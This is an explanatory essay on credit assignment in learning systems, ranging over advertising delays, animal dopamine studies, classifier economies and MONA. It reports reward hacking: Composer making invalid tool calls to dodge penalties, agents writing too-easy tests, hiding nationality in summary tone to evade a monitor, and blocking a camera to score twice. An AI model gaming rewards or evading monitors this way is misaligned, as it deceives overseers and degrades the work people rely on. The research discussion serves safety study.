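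A long stream could contain information that short attempts leave out. An assistant that helps someone sleep better can't tell from one conversation whether its advice worked. If it follows the same person for a year, it can see the result and whether an improvement in March lasted until June. But thousands of actions then separate the advice from the result, the person's job and the seasons change in the meantime, and the assistant has only one person to learn from. To tell whether its advice caused the improvement, it would need either a good model of sleep or similar experience with many other people.

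The case for learning from long streams of experience is a forecast, and its best current support comes from a setting where attempts can be repeated. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) links the argument to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. AlphaProof learned from its own attempts, but a failed proof leaves the problem unchanged, so the system can try again any number of times, and a program can check the result.

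### Adverts and late purchases

Online advertisers can't wait for every outcome before they update their models. Someone who clicks on an advert today may buy the product next month. If the advertiser waits a month for reliable data, its model is always a month out of date. If it counts every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure, it penalises adverts whose buyers take longer to buy.

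Suppose 4 percent of the people who click on advert A eventually buy, and 5 percent of those who click on advert B. Three quarters of A's purchases arrive within a day but only 40 percent of B's. After one day, A has a purchase rate of 3 percent and B of 2 percent, so A looks better even though B eventually leads to more purchases per click.

The advertiser can correct this by learning the delays as well. If a click leads to a purchase with probability $p$, and a fraction $F(e)$ of purchases arrive within time $e$, the probabilities for a click of age $e$ are

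$$P(\text{purchase seen}) = p\,F(e), \qquad P(\text{none seen}) = 1 - p\,F(e)$$

A missing purchase on a recent click is then only weak evidence of failure. Dividing the one-day rates by the fractions gives $3/0.75 = 4$ percent and $2/0.4 = 5$ percent, which are in the correct order. The model has to learn $F$ from older adverts, so this correction works only if new customers take about as long to decide as earlier ones did.

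The late reward usually comes with a label, because the seller's website can record which advert the buyer clicked. This makes the problem easier than the one Pike-Burke and colleagues studied, in which sales arrive as an unlabelled total. But the label doesn't show whether the buyer would have bought the product without the advert. If four in five of the buyers who clicked advert B would have, B caused sales to only 1 percent of the people who clicked it. To measure that effect, the advertiser has to withhold the advert from some people at random.

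### Early proxies for late outcomes

When an outcome takes a year, a company can use an earlier measurement in its place. A subscription service that wants customers to renew might look at whether they use it regularly in the first week. If $a$ is the company's action, $m$ the early measurement and $Y$ the late outcome, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a] = \sum_m P(m \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid m]$$

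The company measures $P(m \mid a)$ this week and estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid m]$ from past customers' data. This is an instance of the prediction view, in which the estimate from past customers serves as the critic. In the key task, holding the key at step 2 is a perfect proxy for the reward at the door.

The formula is correct only if the action affects the outcome entirely through the measurement, and if the measurement still predicts the outcome as it did before. Suppose 60 percent of regular users renewed in the past and 20 percent of other users did. A discount raises the share of regular users from 40 to 60 percent, so the predicted renewal rate rises from 36 to 44 percent. But if the discount attracts bargain hunters and only 40 percent of regular users now renew, the true rate falls to 32 percent. The company would credit the discount with raising renewals and not find out until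 a year later that it had lowered them.

### A coding model trained on its users

Some companies now train language models on the responses of people using them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Release the current version to users.
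2. Collect billions of tokens of interaction and turn users' responses into rewards.
3. Update the model's weights.
4. Test the new version on a set of coding tasks, and release it if it hasn't got noticeably worse.

Because the software tracks each interaction, the company can match a user's response to the edits that led to it. Users usually respond within an hour, so the model learns from its own recent behaviour instead of an older version's. The company reports that, in a test against the existing model, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

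Cursor used a similar method for Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

The amount of data makes this possible. If half of Composer's edits previously stayed in the code, a 2.28 percent increase is about 1.1 percentage points. Detecting it takes about 31,000 edits, by the same calculation as for the key task. One programmer who received 50 edits a day would need almost two years to supply them. The company learns from a stream that never restarts, but many users in it make similar requests, so their luck and moods average out much as they would over repeated trials.

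A model can also exploit gaps in the rewards. The company at first discarded interactions in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. If a difficult request has a 30 percent chance of success, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt gets −0.4 on average, while an invalid call gets 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until the company counted them as failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

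Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer before a user looks at the result. They expect feedback to become rarer but also clearer, since the user will judge a finished piece of work.

### Pigeons on a timer

Animals learn from a single stream of experience that never resets, and they sometimes appear to assign credit wrongly. In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food arrived every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Nearly every bird developed its own habit and repeated it between feedings. Skinner calls this "a sort of superstition" because the bird behaves as if its actions caused the food (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, 2024).

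He explained it by accidental pairing. Whatever the bird happens to be doing when food arrives becomes more frequent, so the bird is more likely to be doing it when food next arrives. A simple model shows that this can happen without any real connection. Suppose a pigeon turns with probability $p$ and otherwise bobs its head, and each feeding makes the current behaviour more likely:

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.1(1-p) \ \text{ if turning}, \qquad p \leftarrow p - 0.1p \ \text{ if bobbing}$$

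The average change in $p$ is $0.1p(1-p) - 0.1(1-p)p = 0$, so feeding does not make either behaviour more likely on average. But every feeding moves $p$ unless $p$ is already 0 or 1, so in the long run each bird settles on one habit. If $p$ starts at 0.5, about half the birds become turners and half become bobbers. Williams found this failure in a simple REINFORCE rule. A pigeon that compared the food with what it expected would avoid the failure, because food that arrives exactly on schedule would match its expectation and strengthen neither behaviour.

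The habits could last a long time. Steele (2019) notes that after the food stopped, one bird made more than 10,000 responses before its habit disappeared.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. The birds behaved more alike than Skinner's account suggests. They did various things in the first two thirds of the interval, then switched to another kind of behaviour as food became due. There was little evidence that this later behaviour had begun with accidental pairings with food.

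Timberlake and Lucas (1985) similarly concluded that the habits probably develop from pigeons' natural feeding behaviour. When they put the food hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled as they do when looking for food on the ground, instead of directing their behaviour at a wall. Skinner wasn't persuaded. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *Upon Further Reflection*, he calls accidental reinforcement some of the best evidence for the power of conditioning, and suggests that this may be why others challenged it.

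If the later explanation is right, the pigeons had learned when food was due and responded with behaviour that evolution had already connected to feeding, rather than crediting arbitrary movements with producing food. This makes credit assignment easier for a single animal, because it doesn't start by treating every possible action as an equally likely cause. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that animals credit whatever came just before a reward.

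### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal the temporal-difference error. The neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward. Once an animal has learned that a light or sound comes before the reward, they respond to that cue instead, and their activity dips if the reward fails to come. Starkweather and Uchida describe the match between the neurons and the theory as exceptional in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reviews a later test with a task of several steps, in which the responses of monkeys' neurons closely followed the size of the predicted error at each step.

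If the theory is correct, animals deal with delay as a critic does, by crediting a cue or action when the forecast rises. But the forecast has to span the time until the reward. In early models, a cue starts a chain of internal states, such as "one second after the sound" and "two seconds after the sound", so that value can pass back along the chain. Gershman (2017) notes that the theory's original match to the data relied on this representation, and that later researchers questioned whether it was adequate.

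### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues that came before it, rather than by predicting rewards from cues. To predict forward, an animal would have to make a forecast from every sight and sound around it. Rewards are rarer, so it can wait for one and then search its memory for what came before. If a cue comes before rewards more often than expected by chance, the animal treats it as a possible cause.

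This is close to the hindsight methods. To use what it has learned, the animal turns the backward probability into a forward one with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward follows cue}) = P(\text{cue came before reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose a sound comes before every reward but occurs ten times as often as the reward. The backward probability is 100 percent, but only 10 percent of the sounds are followed by a reward.

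In the proposed model, called ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause. The researchers designed eleven tests in which this model and the prediction-error theory make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in mice. Several of the results favoured ANCCR:

| What the mice experienced | Prediction-error theory | ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
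| Sucrose at random times, every 12 seconds on average | Response to sucrose falls slightly | Response rises | Rose |
| The delay from sound to sucrose grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the sound falls | Little change | No significant change |
| The sound occurs without sucrose | Response disappears as the mice stop licking | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted it |
| A second sound occurs before the first one's sucrose arrives | Negative response to the second sound | Smaller positive response | Smaller positive response |

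The last test is the closest to a continuous stream, because sounds came at unpredictable times and their waiting periods could overlap. If a sound came during the previous sound's waiting period, a learner that treats each sound as the start of a new trial would conclude that the previous one had brought no reward. The mice quickly learned that sucrose came three seconds after every sound ended.

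### Replies to the retrospective account

The main reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice on an odour, A, that led to water 75 percent of the time. Some mice then also received water without warning on trials that had been blank. These mice licked less in response to A, and their dopamine response to it fell. Other mice received the same extra water, but after another odour, C. They licked as much as before in response to A, and their dopamine response to it fell less.

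In both groups, half of the rewards came after odour A. A learner that only counts how often A came before a reward would treat the groups the same. The prediction-error theory can explain the difference if the animal also assigns a value to the wait between trials. Suppose A has a value of 0.75 and the wait a value of 0.1, so the odour causes an error of 0.65. Unannounced water might raise the value of the wait to 0.4, which reduces the error to 0.35. If odour C comes before the water, the animal can credit C instead, and the value of the wait hardly changes.

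This explanation depends on how the mouse represents the wait. A model with perfect timing of the whole interval predicted a fall in both groups, which doesn't fit the data. Qian and colleagues therefore had to find a suitable representation, though networks trained on prediction errors developed a similar one by themselves. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) accepts their conclusion. But the freedom to choose the representation makes the general theory hard to disprove. An earlier experiment on rats, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, removed the link between one cue and its food and found that a causal model fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard prediction-error model.

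In a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction specific to retrospective learning. Mice first learned that two sounds, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard A alone, without sucrose, until they stopped responding to it. When A led to sucrose again, they relearned it within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. Another group also heard A without sucrose, but with rewarded B trials in between. In this group, 40 percent never relearned A, and the rest relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it.

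According to ANCCR, each reward after B was a reward without A, so it weakened the memory that A comes before rewards. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the mice kept the memory. Rewards also erased the memory when they came in separate sessions, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A. This is hard to explain if mice change a cue's credit only when the cue is present. One prediction-error model reproduced the difference between the first two groups, but not the effects of suppressing dopamine.

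The same laboratory also found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a sound with sucrose about once a minute for some mice and once every ten minutes for others. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn the connection and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. A learner with a fixed step size would have learned about ten times as much from ten times as many pairings. If this holds more widely, it would help animals learn from events that rarely repeat.

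The reward in these mouse experiments didn't depend on what the mouse did, so the experiments show how a mouse connects a delayed reward with a sound, but not how it learns which of its actions caused a reward.

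## How the credit rule shapes what an agent comes to pursue

A credit rule can change what an agent learns as well as how fast it learns. When GPOMDP's credit faded too quickly, the agent learned to take 2 points immediately instead of a key worth 4 points later. An agent can also learn the wrong thing because credit goes to parts of it that contributed nothing, or because reward trains its beliefs along with its actions.

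### Payments between rules

Holland's bucket brigade shows the first of these failures. Each rule in a classifier system responds to certain messages, and when it acts it can post messages that activate other rules. Each rule also has a strength, and rules that match the current situation bid a fraction of their strength for the right to act. The winner transfers its bid to the rule whose message activated it, and any reward from the environment goes to the rule that is acting when the reward arrives.

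Suppose three rules handle the key task. The first takes the key, the second carries it to the door and the third opens the door for 4 points. Each starts with a strength of 10 and bids a tenth of its strength. The first rule's bid leaves the system, because no other rule activated it. Ignoring the coin flips, the strengths develop as follows:

| After cycle | Take the key | Carry it | Open the door |
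|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.3 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 10.03 | 10.84 | 18.13 |
| Long run | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the first cycle, the door rule pays 1 and receives 4. It then bids more, which enriches the carrying rule, and in the third cycle some of the gain reaches the rule that takes the key. In the long run every rule bids 4, which is what the key is worth. If $b$ is a rule's bid and $b'$ the payment it receives, each cycle changes the bid by

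$$b \leftarrow b + 0.1\,(b' - b)$$

This is the temporal-difference update without discounting, with the bid as the forecast.

Holland (1985) explains how the scheme rewards a rule for "setting the stage", which means changing the environment so that a later rule earns more. The later rule can then bid more, and that bid goes to the earlier rule. But a rule only has to send the right message to receive the bid, so the scheme also rewards the idle rules that *The Credit Assignment Problem* calls parasites.

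Suppose a fourth rule does nothing except post the same message as the carrying rule whenever the agent nears the door. It responds directly to the sight of the door, so it pays nothing to the carrying rule or the rule that takes the key. If the fourth rule and the carrying rule share the door rule's payment of 4, each gets 2. The carrying rule's bid then falls to 2, and so does the income of the rule that takes the key. If leaving the key earns 3 points immediately, a rule for leaving it will eventually bid 3 and beat the rule for taking it, which can bid only 2. The agent then gives up 4 points to get 3, even though it has had plenty of experience with the key.

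*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) traces this failure to unclear ownership. Many of Holland's rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the system perform worse. The paper compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each bears only part of the harm. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* adds that Holland's economy doesn't conserve money, so money can appear from nothing.

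### Property rights

Baum's remedy was to give the whole world a single owner at any time. His system, Hayek, is a collection of small computer programs, each with its own money. At every step, it holds an auction:

1. Each program simulates its actions on the current state and estimates how much the resulting state is worth.
2. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, carries out its actions and keeps any reward they bring.
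4. It then receives the winning bid in the next auction.

Everything has an owner, every sale is voluntary, and each payment by one program goes in full to another. An owner can keep what it owns by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

A parasite, meaning a program that does nothing, can't make money this way. The world is worth 4 points once the agent holds the key. To buy it, the parasite has to outbid the useful program that would carry the key to the door, so it pays almost 4 and can sell for no more than 4. Each program also pays a small tax on every instruction it runs, and it disappears if its money falls below its starting capital. Programs that make enough money create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits.

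The bids also work as a critic. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum found that a program's market price comes to approximate the future reward from using it. New programs can enter the market only if they have a higher expected value than their direct competitors.

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle in which the learner is rewarded only for completing a copy of a stack of coloured blocks. Hayek learned to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, whereas competing methods managed at most 8. The researchers then changed Hayek's rules. When they chose the winning bidder at random, with probability proportional to its bid, an owner could no longer refuse to sell, and the system never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks. When they allowed programs to create money, the programs learned to do that instead of solving hard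 puzzles. The puzzles and the reward for solving them stayed the same, so these experiments are good evidence that the payment rule determines which behaviour survives.

Hayek is less suitable for an online agent because its programs simulate their actions before they bid. This is easy with blocks, but in an unfamiliar environment it requires a model.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes later work that changed the auction format and proved that the market's equilibrium gives the best overall policy. *Economy of Minds* (2026) revives Hayek with prompted language models in place of evolved programs. If $a_t$ is the winner at step $t$, $b$ its bid, $r_t$ the reward and $W$ an agent's wealth, the payment rule on the project page of *Economy of Minds* is

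$$W_{a_t} \leftarrow W_{a_t} - b + r_t, \qquad W_{a_{t-1}} \leftarrow W_{a_{t-1}} + b$$

### Learning not to see bad news

Parasites corrupt an agent's choice of actions, but if reward also trains the agent's beliefs, it can corrupt those too. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes imagines redesigning the human brain so that whenever something very bad happens, backpropagation adjusts the whole brain to make it less likely to happen again. In his example, a camper with this brain, Ned, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards Ned is less keen on camping, as intended, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

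Reward can train an agent to overlook a danger if recognising it is punished more, on average, than overlooking it. Suppose recognising a spider frightens Ned, which counts as −1, but lets him avoid a bite. A spider he doesn't recognise bites him one time in 20, and each bite counts as −10. Recognising a spider then scores −1 and overlooking one scores −0.5 on average, so reward trains Ned to overlook spiders, and he suffers more bites. If spiders bit one time in five, overlooking one would score −2 on average, and reward would keep his vision accurate. These numbers don't affect a visual system that learns by prediction, because its corrections depend only on whether the shape was a spider.

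Byrnes argues that brains avoid the problem by training different parts on different signals. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem not to learn. If they learned to maximise a signal they calculated themselves, they could raise it without improving the animal's behaviour.

A single reward signal can also be unsuitable for training two different decisions. Byrnes gives the example of a bird that has to sing well and choose between practising and looking for food. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that allocates its time should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. According to Byrnes, the two parts evolved to receive separate reward signals, which solves this problem.

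Byrnes expects safe AI systems to need something similar. If a system's desire to invent a better solar panel also influences what it tells people about its work, the system may choose its words to manipulate them. He would train the part that chooses words on a separate reward for clear and honest communication, although he has no specific plan for doing this. He also warns that parts with different training signals may try to trick one another.

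### Should practical concerns influence beliefs?

Demski agrees that letting reward influence beliefs is risky, but he dislikes splitting an agent into one part that maximises reward and another that maximises accuracy, because he thinks the result looks like two agents. If the reward-maximising part broke free of the other, it would destroy the structure that made it an effective agent.

His more practical objection is that an agent needs to predict what matters. Suppose the agent in the key task has room to remember either whether it has the key or a clue that predicts the colours of ten lights on the way to the door, but not both. The lights have no effect on its reward. Remembering the clue allows ten correct predictions per cycle, while remembering the key allows only one. A predictor trained on accuracy alone will therefore remember the clue, and the agent will have no forecast that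 distinguishes holding the key from leaving it behind.

Two readers of Demski's essay defended the separation. One compared their own beliefs to a pocket calculator, which is useful without sharing its owner's goals. The other objected that an ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve accuracy, rather than pursuing accuracy as a goal. Demski agreed that he had exaggerated, but still thought the procedure needed protection. As one safeguard, he suggested giving the predictor access to the rest of the agent's plans so that it can account for them. A third reader described a theory of learning with incomplete models in which belief updates depend on the agent's goals, which removes the separation.

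An agent could meet both concerns by choosing which questions its predictor works on for their usefulness and training the answers for accuracy. Byrnes describes something close to this in the brain, where some higher-level sensory areas seem to get a reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. In the key task, giving extra weight to the accuracy of predictions about the door would lead the agent to remember the key, without making it more likely to believe that it has the key when it doesn't. The agent would still have two kinds of training signal, so this doesn't give Demski the unified learning he wants.

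### When selection brings back a hidden incentive

Designers sometimes limit credit to keep a learner from pursuing certain effects. A news recommender can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. If it gets credit only for the current click, training does not reward the second method. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this protection can fail when another process selects among learners.

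In one of their tests, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. At each step it defects or cooperates, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting gains half a point now but loses one point at the next step. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The agents learned with REINFORCE and $\gamma = 0$, so each action got credit only for its immediate reward. Trained on their own, they almost never learned to cooperate.

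Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks the agents by their reward on the interval's last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and the credit rule inside each agent stayed the same. Selection copies the cooperators because steady cooperators get a reward of 0, while steady defectors get −1/2.

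An agent that cooperates earns more in this game but fails the test, because a designer who sets $\gamma = 0$ wants an agent with no incentive to influence its own future situation. Selection among agents is a form of the whole-policy view, which credits a policy with all its effects during a trial, including any the designer meant the agent to ignore.

Cooperation emerged even when selection happened after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it tends to receive a higher reward. A related error occurred in Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ and no selection, which kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The agent can't see its previous action and usually repeats it, so it mostly receives a reward of −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. It therefore credits the current action with a difference caused by the previous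 one.

In another test, which involved only prediction, the learner had to forecast two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if its forecast for the second number was above 0.5, the first number would be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not raise the second forecast above 0.5 to get this reduction, but learners in large populations often did.

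As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then went to the next agent to arrive, so cooperators no longer had an advantage. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level in most cases, but it still reached 20 percent with ten agents and selection after every step.

The remedy failed in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news service, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. Population-based training improved the recommenders' accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, those trained this way caused more change than others with the same accuracy. Because the researchers had built these effects into the simulation, the experiment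 shows that selection can strengthen them but doesn't estimate their size on real platforms.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits credit to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. It addresses hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. People may not recognise the first step as part of a hack, but an ordinary learner can still discover it because credit for the final reward flows back to that step.

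MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent to choose the action with the highest score at the current step:

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname*{argmax}_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the action.

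In the key task, an overseer who knows about keys and doors could give 4 points of approval for taking the key. The agent would learn to take it without tracing any reward back from the door. Now suppose the agent can also loosen a wire at step 1, which makes the door pay out 10 points by mistake. An ordinary learner would credit this action with 10 points and come to prefer it, even if nobody had noticed the wire. A MONA agent would get only the approval the overseer gives for loosening a wire, which is probably none.

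The overseer's approval serves as the critic, but unlike a usual critic, the overseer must not learn from what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods in the two language-model tasks:

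| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but too easy | Better programs |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Summaries with the nationality hidden in their tone | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and scoring twice | Pushing in one block |

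In the programming task, a language model was rewarded first for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and then for writing code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the second reward, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

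In the loan task, the researchers designed the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities than for others, without mentioning nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, and it was about as high as an agent could get without using nationality.

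In the camera task, a small grid world, the researchers varied how many steps of future reward counted towards an action. When only the current step's reward counted, the agent pushed in one block as intended. As they increased the number of steps, it began to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a setting that worked without hacking.

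### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons its overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such an agent would find a move like this difficult or impossible to learn. This is a loss in Go, where the reward measures exactly what the designer wants. When the reward is imperfect, the same restriction also keeps the agent from learning harmful strategies that nobody understands.

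MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer therefore has to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

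### Approval based on outcomes

The protection also disappears if the approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each rewritten application, then used the score for that decision as the approval for the rewriting step. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

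A decision based on cash flow is right about 70 percent of the time, while one based on nationality is always right. When summaries are scored by outcomes, one that reveals nationality can therefore earn up to 30 percentage points more credit than an honest one. The credit is accurate because the hidden signal improves the score. VinePPO also values steps by their outcomes. More precise credit of this kind helps an agent find the steps that raise its score, including those the designer would have rejected.

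The risk depends on how much the approval relies on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for the overseer to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task. Having the overseer predict how useful an action will be to the agent is somewhat less restrictive and still fairly safe. At the other extreme, the overseer could watch the whole attempt and base approval on the final reward, which would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

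*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a learned model on the camera task. One classifier predicted whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the released data from the original experiments with a neural network, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the task 91.5 percent of the time, while the agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. In the best run with learned approval, the agent also never hacked the task, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

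That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes its poor result to too little training. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat at it either.

### Demski's conjecture about short-sightedness

MONA makes an agent short-sighted on purpose. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski conjectures that learning through a model always produces some short-sightedness. He also claims that learning to act requires either learning to predict or built-in predictions. Together, these claims would mean that no method of learning gives an agent an incentive to pursue its goals through all the effects of its behaviour. Demski calls the idea "pretty out there" and doesn't claim to believe it with high probability.

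The prediction test of Krueger and colleagues shows the kind of short-sightedness Demski means. Gradient descent moved each forecast towards what the learner had observed, even though a worse forecast now would make the next number easier to predict. Demski's own example is an agent based on logical induction, which fails at a problem where it can work out what a simpler predictor has already forecast about it. He can repair the agent for that problem, but he expects every such repair to fail on some other problem.

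Evolution and policy gradients are ways of learning to act without prediction, but Demski suggests that they may be short-sighted too. Episodic policy gradients ignore anything that happens after an episode ends, and he thinks evolution also seems short-sighted, though he doesn't say in what sense. Even if he is right about each method, a system built from short-sighted learners can behave differently from its parts. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, each agent credited its actions only with immediate reward, but selection among the agents still favoured those that gave up some immediate reward for a better reward at the next step.
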